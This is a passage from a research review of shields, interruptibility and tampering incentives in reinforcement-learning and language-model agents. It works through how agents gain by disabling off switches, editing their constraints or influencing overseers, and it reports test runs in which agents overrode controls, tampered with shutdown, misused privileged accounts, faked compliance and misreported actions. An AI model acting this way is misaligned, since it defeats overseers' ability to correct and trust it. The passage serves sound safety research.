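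Leike and colleagues tested two deep learning agents on the off switch. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, left the button alone, while A2C learned to press it. In the other environment, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version using the Sarsa update learned to walk around it.

Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with their four algorithms. For the whisky test, they used a smaller grid and made the drunken agent more likely to stumble away from the gold.

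| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms did the right thing in both environments. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, just as it values the warehouse as if nobody could interrupt the agent. The evidence for Virtual Sarsa on the off switch is a little weaker than it looks in the table, because individual runs switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate they used in that environment probably caused the switching.

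Leike and colleagues had suspected that the important distinction was between off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it draws the next action from its current policy, as on-policy algorithms do, but behaves like Q-learning in both environments.

### Which action does the agent learn from?

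Rainbow's result on the off switch depended on the program updating its estimate for the executed move when the interruption replaced the agent's proposed move. Leike and colleagues had to modify their implementation so that it did this.

If the program credits the reward to the proposed action instead, the agent learns as if the constraint were part of the environment. In the off-switch example, proposing "work" with the switch intact would earn 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the agent would estimate its value at 5. Even a Q-learning agent would then learn to disable the switch.

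Under an earlier theorem by Alshiekh and colleagues, a suitable learning algorithm converges to the best policy its shield allows. The theorem treats the shield and the environment as one combined process, so the agent learns what happens when it proposes an action. Langlois and Everitt's Q-learning agent instead learns what happens when the environment receives an action, so the two results don't conflict. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) notes that designers can combine an external shield with any learning algorithm. The shield's protection holds whichever one they choose, but the choice still affects whether the agent learns to work around the shield.

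Designers can use the same distinction to get the right behaviour in both grid environments. If they credited the executed action when a human interrupts the agent, and the proposed action when the agent is drunk, a Q-learning agent would leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky. But they would have to know in advance which kind of intervention to expect. The method also fails when the overruling depends on more than the agent's policy in its current state, as it does in Simulation-Oversight.

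Other routine design choices also affect what an agent learns from being overruled. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before it relies on an estimate, which speeds up learning. Leike and colleagues limited this to one step, because with three steps the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The rewards from the extra steps include the effects of overruling. Learning from those effects helps with the whisky, but it could also give an agent an incentive to disable an off switch.

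### A constraint that never lets go

These theorems assume that the agent repeatedly executes every action in every state, because that is how it learns what each action is worth. A shield that always blocks an action violates this assumption, and the agent's estimate for that action stays at whatever value the programmer initially gave it.

Suppose the overseer in the off-switch example always replaces "work" with "stop" while the switch is intact, and all estimates start at 0. The agent never learns that working with an intact switch would bring 10. It estimates that leaving the switch alone is worth 0 and that disabling it is worth 9, so a Q-learning agent disables the switch. If the estimates started at 20, it would leave the switch alone.

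Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by making interruptions unreliable during training. When someone presses the button, the interruption takes effect only with probability θ, which gradually rises towards 1. In one of their schedules, θ at step t is 1 − c/log(t), where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of button presses would still have no effect after a million steps. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also stresses that the method only works if θ changes slowly enough.

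So a constraint that is hard from the first step of training is in tension with a proof that the agent will learn to ignore it. Where a failed interruption could kill someone, designers can't let 7% of interruptions fail so that the agent learns the right values. They could let interruptions fail in a simulation instead. *Enter the Matrix* similarly proposes that an interrupted agent continue its task in a virtual world, so that interruptions don't reduce its reward. This requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the real task.

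### Taking the shield away

An agent that ignores its shield has no reason to get around it, but it hasn't learned to behave safely by itself. The Q-learning agent in Simulation-Oversight proposes exploiting the flaw every time, and would succeed as soon as the supervisor left.

Könighofer and colleagues measured this dependence in their two-player version of Snake, using a deep Q-learning agent. Ordinary shields blocked risky moves without giving the agent any feedback. "Informed" shields also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every move they blocked. A strict shield blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of a collision, and a permissive one allowed risks of up to 50%.

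All the shielded agents received more reward during training than the agent without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues then had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield. The following results are for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks by cutting off its opponent.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
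| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 925 |

When the agents were tested with a shield, how they had been trained made little difference. When they were tested without one, the agent that had trained without a shield won the most games and had the fewest collisions. It had crashed during training and learned from the losses. The agents trained with an ordinary shield had never experienced a collision, so they could rate a fatal move as highly as a safe one.

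Feedback about blocked moves helped only partly. A strict informed shield considerably reduced collisions for a more cautious agent that concentrated on eating apples. But in most of the experiments, policies trained with any kind of shield were less safe on their own than policies trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the informed shields may have penalised moves too long before any collision they could lead to, making it harder for the agent to learn what the danger was. They conclude that a shield used in training should stay in place afterwards.

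*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests shielding an agent early in training and gradually removing the shield as the agent learns constraints of its own. Könighofer and colleagues didn't test gradual removal, so their results don't rule it out. But good performance behind a shield isn't evidence that an agent is ready to work without one, so developers would have to test the actions the agent proposes, including those the shield blocks.

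An agent can also depend on a shield without being indifferent to it. The Road Runner agent described earlier learned to exploit a weakness in its Blocker, and Langlois and Everitt cite this as an example of a problem that a better choice of algorithm might prevent.

### Policy gradients and language models

Developers mostly train today's language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. No published work seems to extend Langlois and Everitt's theorems to these methods, although a brief search could have missed it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible.

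Langlois and Everitt ran one experiment with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The agent chooses among three levers with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but a mechanism can overrule it, favouring the levers it is least likely to choose. An agent that always proposes the best lever gets it only about 2% of the time. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa still always proposed the best lever, and their average reward was −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to propose the worst lever most of the time and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its choices almost evenly between the two better levers and averaged −0.54. It neither ignored the overruling nor exploited it, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

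A2C, which is also a policy-gradient method, learned to disable the off switch. This is to be expected because REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed it, including the effects of any later overruling. In the off-switch example, disabling the switch leads to a total reward of 9 and leaving it alone leads to 5 on average, so training favours disabling it.

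Most related work on policy gradients is about learning efficiently under constraints. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes action masking, which sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero before the agent chooses and uses the adjusted probabilities in the update. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), Huang and Ontañón proved in 2020 that this keeps the gradient unbiased. Without masking, an agent that learns to avoid an invalid action in one state can also become much less likely to choose it in states where that action is allowed.

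An unbiased gradient points towards policies that earn more reward with the mask in place. If the mask depends only on the current state, the agent gains nothing by disguising its policy, but it can still gain by moving to states where fewer actions are masked. Masking therefore appears to leave the adversarial state incentive intact. Correcting actions after the agent chooses them can cause a different problem. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when some of the actions with the highest reward are unsafe, gradients that pass through the correction can be wrong and stall learning.

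A language-model agent usually proposes an action by writing a tool call, and it receives any refusal as a message. Training then normally assigns the resulting reward to the proposed call, so the constraint acts as part of the environment. Suppose developers compare eight attempts at the off-switch example and reinforce those that score above the average, as in the training method used by Li and Shi. Four attempts disable the switch and score 9 each. The other four leave it alone, and the overseer stops two of them, so they score 10, 10, 0 and 0. The four attempts that disable the switch all beat the overall average of 7, while the other four fall 2 points below it on average, so this round of training makes disabling the switch more likely.

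If the developers left out the two interrupted attempts, the average would rise to about 9.3 and training would favour plain work. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if overseers mostly interrupt attempts that are going badly, the remaining attempts make a reckless plan look safer than it is.

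## What if the agent can change its own constraints?

In the off-switch gridworld, the button that disabled the interruption was in the warehouse, within the agent's reach. Most real constraints are also part of the world the agent acts on. A shield is a program on a computer, its rules are in a file, and people with passwords maintain both. If the agent can affect any of these, its actions can change which actions are admissible later.

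An agent that can change its own constraints can be modelled with a state (x, c), where x is the ordinary situation and c is the set of rules in force. The admissible actions are then A(x, c) instead of A(x), and an action can change c as well as x. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a similar model, with a "constraint structure" φₜ that sets what an agent may perceive, do and change at time t. Two non-learning components enforce this structure, which can change only with explicit approval.

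### What a restriction is worth removing

Suppose the agent in the off-switch example can also edit the shield's rules, which subtracts 0.5 from its reward. Editing lifts every ban, so the agent can then disable the switch. This plan is worth 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5, regardless of which actions the designers banned.

| Forbidden | Best strategy without editing | Worth | Gain from editing first |
|---|---|---|---|
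| Nothing | Disable the switch | 9 | −0.5 |
| Disabling | Run a copy elsewhere | 8 | 0.5 |
| Disabling and copying | Persuade the overseer | 7 | 1.5 |
| Disabling, copying and persuading | Plain work | 5 | 3.5 |

In this example, the stricter a constraint is, the more the agent gains by changing it. The agent gains most by removing the complete ban, which is the only constraint that restores the overseer's chance of stopping the agent.

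In general, the gain from editing is the value of the best unrestricted plan, minus the value of the best admissible plan, minus the value lost in making the edit. Another ban can lower the value of the best admissible plan but never raise it, so the gain never falls as designers add bans, unless the bans also make editing harder. The gain also grows with the reward for the job. If that reward is 20, editing and then disabling is worth 18.5, which is 8.5 more than plain work.

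An unreliable edit can also be worth attempting. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the agent falls back on its best admissible strategy. Under the complete ban, the attempt is worth 9p + 5(1 − p) − 0.5, which exceeds the 5 the agent gets without trying if p is above 1/8. If the designers forbid only disabling, the agent can already get 8 by copying, so the attempt is worthwhile only if p is above 1/2.

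Looser rules would reduce this incentive, but only by letting the agent avoid shutdown without tampering. Making permitted work more rewarding doesn't have that drawback. For example, if the chance of a switch-off were 0.1 instead of 0.5, plain work would be worth 9, and an agent under the complete ban would lose 0.5 by editing its constraints.

### When does an incentive to tamper exist?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow means one variable may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

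On their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. The off-switch example with editable rules contains such a path:

decision to edit → rules in force → executed action → job completed → reward

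The incentive requires a path, but a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow only means that one variable can depend on another. For example, when the designers forbid nothing, the diagram is the same, but the agent still loses 0.5 by editing and so has no incentive to do it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that, for problems with a single decision, every diagram with such a path fits at least one case in which the incentive exists. Designers who want to rule out the incentive using only the diagram therefore have to break the path.

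Such an incentive also differs from an intention. Ward and colleagues explain that the incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling a variable. A diagram can therefore show that an agent might benefit from weakening a rule, but not why a particular agent changed the file.

Everitt and colleagues add that if every path from a variable to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else. A rule that the agent can read but nobody enforces affects the reward only through what the agent then chooses, so an agent that maximises reward can ignore the rule and gains nothing by rewriting it. A shield acts after the agent has chosen, so its path to the reward bypasses the agent's decision. Outside enforcement therefore creates a reason to tamper that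 an unenforced rule doesn't.

### From reward functions to constraints

Everitt and colleagues developed this analysis for agents that can alter their own reward function. In their grid world, a user wants diamonds moved to a goal area, but the reward function at first rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard optimal agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

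One remedy is to have the agent evaluate every plan by its current reward function, so that a later change cannot make a plan look better. The result depends on how the agent predicts its own future behaviour. If it predicts that a new reward function would change its later actions, it may have reason to preserve the current one. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always pursue its current reward function has no reason to cause or prevent a change, so it passes the user and gathers diamonds, as intended.

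This remedy does not work for constraints. Editing the shield's rules does not change the reward function, and the agent's current reward function gives 10 for a completed job, so the edit is still worth 8.5. The proofs behind the remedy also assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's choices. A shield can't be private in this sense, because its purpose is to change which actions reach the environment.

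A closer equivalent would be an agent that judges every plan by its current rules. Under the complete ban, it would treat disabling as impossible even after an edit, so it would value the edit at 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and leave the rules alone. The earlier Q-learning agent also leaves them alone, because it ignores future overruling and so treats an edit as a waste of 0.5. But neither agent has a reason to protect the rules. If a disk error deleted the ban, the first agent would plan without it and disable the switch.

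Two other results do carry over to shields. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original reward function can't penalize the agent once a new one has replaced it. Similarly, a shield can't block actions once the agent has replaced it. They also study agents that corrupt the reward function's inputs. A shield can fail in the same way, even with its rules intact, if it receives false information about the state. An agent that uses the same observations as the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them for planning. It doesn't have that reason to keep a shield's inputs accurate if the shield has separate sensors.

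### Protecting the rules with the rules

Constraint integrity means that the mechanism and rules enforcing a constraint stay as their designers set them. Designers can include this condition in the safety specification, but the specification has to refer to the original rules c₀, for example as G(c = c₀). The specification "The agent always obeys the rules in force" would let an agent edit the rules and then disable the switch, because the edited rules would allow it.

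The calculation of the winning region also needs to change. The deletion procedure keeps a state if at least one action there is safe. This is correct only when the shield can force the agent to take that action. After an edit, plain work is still available, so the procedure would keep the edited state and allow the edit, even though the shield can no longer force anything there. In states where the agent has altered the shield, the procedure should instead require every available action to be safe. It would then delete the edited state because disabling is possible there, and the shield would block the edit without a separate rule against editing. This works only if the designers' model includes the edit and its effects.

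The condition may also have to cover how the agent learns. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that monitoring and sandboxing are incomplete if an agent can modify what it can represent, how it updates, or which changes to itself it accepts. Such an agent could keep performing well while later corrections had less and less effect.

Even a shield that protects its own rules depends on an operating system, hardware and people, which also need protection. Every proof stops this regress by treating some part as fixed. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) calls the agent's computing core "Platonic" because his model places it outside the world that can change, although a real core can lose power or be damaged.

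A finite number of layers could be enough for a particular job. Suppose the agent has to change k separate layers of protection before it can disable the switch, and each change subtracts 0.5 from the plan's value. The plan is then worth 9 − 0.5k, which is less than plain work is worth if there are more than eight layers. A job with a reward of 20 would need more than 18. This assumes that no single change defeats several layers at once, as one made with a stolen administrator's password might.

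The people who approve rule changes are the hardest part of the regress to specify. If rules can change only with their approval, the agent can gain by influencing them, and it is difficult to write a rule about actions that captures persuasion. *The Veto Variable* argues that even a benevolent goal may not protect these people from influence. Suppose an agent values the total welfare of a million people, ten of whom can override it. If controlling those ten destroyed their welfare entirely, the total would fall by only one part in 100,000, so a slightly larger gain elsewhere would outweigh the loss.

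That argument assumes that total welfare is the sum of each person's welfare, that only the ten overseers are harmed, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. The last assumption seems the most important. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would lose that benefit by controlling them, and the loss would not shrink as the population grew.

### Removing the reason to tamper

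Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they prefer designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built and tested such a design for agents that can corrupt their own feedback.

Their agent learns from approval, a score for how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. At each step it tries only to maximise the immediate score. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It executes one and asks the overseer to score the other, and it learns only from that score.

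Suppose the overseer gives work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives next. An ordinary agent gets 10 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose a decoupled agent tampers in 30% of steps. On average, its questions about work bring 1 + 3 = 4 and its questions about tampering bring 0 + 3 = 3. The corruption raises both averages equally, so training still favours work. In the policy-gradient version, the update for a question k in state s is proportional to

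(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s),

where δ is the true approval and c the corruption. Because the agent draws k independently of the action that caused the corruption, the part containing c averages to zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world, where an agent collected apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to reach one worth 10. The distance between two blocks in the same world encoded the score the agent received as feedback, so the agent could change that score by moving the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed scores ever differed by more than 10.

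| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, sent directly | 6% | 14.8 |

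The agent that received true rewards directly had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, and the best decoupled agent matched that rate. Most of the improvement over standard learning came with approval and short-sighted optimisation, before decoupling was added. The agents with ordinary approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't seek the blocks out. Ordinary approval may not be enough protection in tasks where opportunities to tamper are common.

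The penalty failed even though its detector had caught all tampering by a separate agent. An agent that trained against the detector eventually learned to tamper without setting it off, and did so in 46% of episodes. The difference between 78% and 84% means little, because results for standard agents varied by about 20 points between runs.

Uesato and colleagues took the approval scores from a network they had trained with access to the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could give equally good scores. People would have to judge actions that the agent never takes. The proof also assumes that corruption affects all questions equally. That assumption fails for actions that raise only their own scores, and Uesato and colleagues think it is too strong for many real settings.

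Decoupling would help protect constraints if the overseer scored editing them lower than doing the task without editing them. The agent would then have no reason to edit them, even though an edit would make the task more likely to succeed. But an overseer who mistook the edit for routine maintenance might approve it, and decoupling wouldn't correct that mistake.

Holtman removes a similar incentive by compensating the agent when people upload a new reward function. The agent receives its expected value under the old function minus its expected value under the new one. In the off-switch example, lifting the complete ban raises the agent's value from 5 to 9, so an equivalent adjustment would subtract 4. Editing the ban and disabling the switch would then be worth 8.5 − 4 = 4.5, less than just working. The agent must not be able to edit the formula that makes the adjustment.

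In Holtman's simulated car factory, people decide after six steps that they want electric cars instead of petrol cars, and the agent can spend resources on lobbying to delay the change. The agent lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect, unless it receives compensation, in which case it never lobbies. In a second version, people who see the agent ignoring their update sabotage its petrol-car equipment. The compensated agent now lobbies at intermediate levels of influence, because the compensation formula uses the value of an imagined future in which the agent ignores the update and people sabotage its equipment.

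The compensated agent also plans as though its reward function will never change, which Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. In one simulation, it stops production to build petrol-car machinery just before the switch to electric cars, and never uses the machinery.

### Safety zones

Deterrence leaves the incentive in place but adds a penalty that outweighs it. Holtman describes a factory whose computing core is in a separate building, surrounded by five metres of mostly empty space. If sensors on the core detect anything entering this safety zone, they alert human responders, and the agent's reward function subtracts a penalty.

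An agent that has already corrupted its core might never receive the penalty for doing so. The zone avoids this problem by applying the penalty as the agent approaches the core, while the original reward function is still in place, and the agent takes the penalty into account when it compares plans.

Holtman also caps the reward from production at twice the expected rate, which limits what the agent could gain by feeding itself false production figures. In the off-switch example, with a cap of 20, tampering could bring at most 15 more than plain work. If detection were certain, any penalty above 15 would outweigh that gain.

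An enormous penalty would give the agent a reason to divert resources from making cars to protecting the core against natural disasters and possible attackers. The agent might then endanger people who had no intention of attacking the core.

Whether a penalty deters the agent depends on what the agent predicts, so working sensors are not enough. In one of Holtman's thought experiments, the agent paints a robot with pink polka dots and sends it into the core building. The sensors would detect the robot, but the agent has never encountered such a case and wrongly puts the chance of a penalty at 0.027% per time step. A penalty of 15 then reduces the plan's expected value by only about 0.004 per step. Holtman considers this error unlikely and suggests using simulations to estimate how often similar errors occur.

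He also proposes a second, sacrificial zone around a button in the factory. The agent gets a higher reward for reaching this button undetected than for reaching the core, and pressing it shuts the agent down. An agent that found a gap in the sensors would have a reason to reveal it there first.

### Rules that the agent helps to write

An agent that can't edit a rule may still influence the data or approval from which a program learns it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues analyse this problem for reward functions in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes, on average, which reward function the process learns.

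Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. The child adopts the first answer as its goal. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, the child asks her and gets 9. They prove that an unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to take an action that is sure to lose reward under every possible goal. Any riggable process can lead an agent to do this if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

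The same problem arises if a shield learns from the first supervisor the agent asks whether to permit disabling. Suppose one supervisor always permits it and another always forbids it, and asking either subtracts 0.5. If the designers have also forbidden copying and persuading, asking the permissive supervisor is worth 8.5, the same as editing the file, so protecting the file would accomplish nothing.

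Avoiding a question can also be a form of rigging. In a grid-world experiment, an agent could ask a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until the agent asked, its reward was an equal mix of the rewards for the two careers. It never asked and went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 but which was worth −0.1 under the doctor reward. A shield that partly trusts unreviewed actions would create the same incentive to avoid review, which is a reason to refuse such actions by default.

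A process can be unriggable and still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that is rewarded for winning and assigned to White or Black by a coin toss. Before the toss, the program can arrange to receive the opposite reward, so that it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier. Each reward function remains equally likely. Similarly, an agent might change which requests a shield approves without changing the share it approves, and an auditor who checked only the approval rate would miss the change.

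The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that what it learns depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change. If both parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals the answer. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. If an agent is told to follow the instruction that someone will put in an envelope in an hour, it can write the instruction itself. But if it must follow the instruction that people would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

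For a shield, the counterfactual rule would be the one that supervisors would have approved if the agent had not influenced them. Somebody has to estimate this rule. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it in the counterfactual case. An agent can also have a reason to use undesirable means, such as interrogating people, to learn the rule faster.

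Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with the need to repair rules that turn out to be wrong. For reward functions, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining an uninfluenceable learning process with an agent that plans as if that process will never change. The agent would then have no reason to resist if its users replaced the process with one that keeps the current reward function. The users could then continue to correct that function by hand.

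## What have tests on language-model agents shown?

Language-model agents act by writing tool calls, which have no effect until other software carries them out. Developers can put a shield at that step.

### Checking a call before it runs

*ActGov* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a program intercepts every call the language model proposes to make to its tools. The program first limits the agent to the tools its task requires, then checks the call against further security rules. An isolated language model may answer narrow questions about the context, such as where a value in the call came from, but fixed rules determine whether the call runs.

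*LEANGUARD* (2026) comes closer to the mathematical certainty of a classical shield. Its developers write policies in Lean 4, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and have proved that the checking program applies these policies exactly as formally defined. A policy can refer to the current state and to earlier steps. In tests with five small and medium-sized Qwen models on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. Guarded agents executed none, which is expected because the same policy was used to block calls and to count violations.

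The shields in the earlier grid worlds either gave the agent a list of admissible actions or replaced a bad choice. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts both ideas to language models. Its "prompt shield" refuses a bad call and returns a message that suggests a better one. Its "token shield" acts while the model is still writing, blocking the tokens (word fragments) of an unsafe call and raising the probability of those that would move the task forward. This requires access to the model's next-token probabilities, which isn't always available.

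### What happens to the classical assumptions

A classical shield relies on a short list of actions, a model of everything the environment can do, and a correct specification. Anand and colleagues also calculate their shield from a game between agent and environment, but they need substitutes for all three. Their running example is an agent that books business trips under a company manual. It must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if it has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class, or never booked anything.

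The arguments of a tool call can be any text or number, so the list of possible actions is no longer short. Anand and colleagues therefore use the game only to decide which tools the agent may call, and use a solver to check the arguments against logical conditions. The shield also has to keep track of which arguments belong together. For example, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't allow the agent to book a trip from Toronto to Montreal.

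The environment is harder to model because a tool can return a paragraph of ordinary prose. A second language model, the "labeler", translates the task and some of the replies into events defined in the game. If the labeler wrongly reports an urgent reason, the shield will allow the booking even though the shield itself is working correctly.

The specification comes from the manual, which people wrote for other people. One language model translates it into temporal logic, another writes test cases, and a third settles their disagreements. Anand and colleagues note that agreement between the models is evidence of a correct translation, not proof. Translation errors matter because a shield enforces a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of translation the field's main bottleneck.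 On one benchmark for a formal planning language, GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Those tests used planning problems, not safety rules, and didn't include the repeated checking that Anand and colleagues use.

The game still lets the shield look ahead, so it blocks a call that would leave the agent unable to finish the job without breaking the manual, even if the call itself breaks no rule. The shield also stops the agent from declaring the job done while a booking is outstanding, and suggests a step that would help. It can't force a booking to succeed, but this addresses the complaint that an agent can satisfy a safety specification by doing nothing. Anand and colleagues report that, in tests on three benchmarks covering eight domains, small open models with the shield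 followed the manuals better than proprietary models without it.

### How often do agents take a forbidden shortcut?

The need for a shield depends partly on how often agents propose actions it would have to block. *Instrumental Choices* measured what agents did with real tools in simulated workplaces, unlike the OLMo-3 study described earlier, which scored what a model wrote about imagined situations. Each of the seven workplace tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that would help the agent succeed. Ten models attempted eight variants of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

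A program checked the files and services at the end of each run and found 84 cases of shortcut-taking. The researchers added two more after reading the logs, bringing the total to 86, or 5.1%. *Instrumental Choices* gives the following breakdown by task.

| Task | Shortcut | Cases in 240 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cloud services within budget | Take credits from another team without approval | 37 |
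| Continue a staged software release | Override the maintenance controls | 19 |
| Finish an analysis before the machine is retired | Tamper with the shutdown or forge the submission | 17 |
| Preserve a model's training run | Disable cost and shutdown controls | 6 |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use a privileged account meant for others | 4 |
| Resolve support tickets | Leave hidden notes for later sessions | 2 |
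| Get a ledger through an audit | Make a transfer into a restricted reserve | 1 |

The first three tasks account for 73 of the 86 cases. Results varied just as much between models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro together produced 57 cases, in about 17% of their runs. The other eight models produced 29 cases in 1,344 runs, or 2.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. The gap between the two groups was 14.8 percentage points, but its size is uncertain because there were so few tasks and models. Resampling the tasks and models gave a range from 3.4 to 28.4 points.

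The variants changed the conditions one at a time. *Instrumental Choices* mostly reports the differences between variants, and the following counts are calculated from those differences.

| Variant | Cases in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
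| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The headline rate of 5.1% includes 18 cases in which the rules permitted the shortcut. In the four variants that combined a clear ban with an open official route, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%. This is probably the better estimate of how often these models broke a clear rule without much need to. They rarely needed the shortcut, because they completed nearly 99% of tasks whenever the official route was open.

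The number of cases fell from 17 to 1 when the rules permitted the shortcut but it no longer helped. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. The drop supports the idea that agents take such actions for what the actions achieve. However, *Instrumental Choices* cautions that it records behaviour, not motives, and it found no evidence of coherent planning against users.

A later review of the logs, done with the help of language models, supported 83 of the 86 cases. In the other three, the agent had followed the official procedure and apparently triggered the scoring program by accident. Those three include the only two cases attributed to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents may also have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. Only 11 runs contained a clear remark about being tested, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

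So these violations are uncommon in short, ordinary tasks, but still too common for a large company to ignore. At a rate of 2%, an agent that handled 1,000 such tasks a day would break a clear rule about 20 times. That rate isn't a reliable estimate for any particular deployment, because it varied from zero to much higher depending on the model and the task.

### When the permitted route is blocked

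Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the number of cases from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. The off-switch example gives a reason to expect this. If plain work could never complete the job, it would be worth 0 instead of 5, and disabling the switch would gain the agent 9 instead of 4. Even so, the agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of these runs, usually leaving the task unfinished.

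Shields also block routes and can redirect an agent to a harmful substitute. In 74 of the 83 supported cases in *Instrumental Choices*, the agent tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when that stalled. In 69 of them, the agent had already opened a document that set out the relevant rules or limits. A missing document therefore can't explain most of the violations, though an agent may have opened the document without taking in the rule.

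A follow-up experiment with the two Gemini models tested three remedies on the three tasks with the most cases: a general reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the prompt, and an official tool for reporting that the agent was stuck. With the official route blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without a remedy and in 4 of 18 with each remedy. Gemini Pro improved much more than Gemini Flash. With the reporting tool, 14 of the 18 runs also ended with an accepted report, so the operators would have known what had gone wrong.

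None of these remedies was a hard constraint, and some agents found ways to appear compliant. In the software-release task, agents switched on the maintenance override, finished the release and then switched the override off. One agent used the reporting tool only after completing the forbidden release. Inspecting the final settings might miss the temporary override, but a shield that checked each call would have stopped agents from switching it on.

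An agent with no permitted way forward may also mislead the people it works for. In one run, Gemini Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* reports more extensive deception in its GPT-4o experiment, described earlier. As long as the simulated bank assistant could disclose information, step out of its role or refer the customer elsewhere, it invented no technical faults in 360 turns, even when its instructions hinted at doing so. After the researchers ruled out such responses, it invented faults in six of eight sessions of 60 turns each. The behaviour was slight in two of those six, and the experiment used one older model under deliberately impossible instructions. But the result, like those with the reporting tool, supports always including an honest way to stop among the admissible actions.

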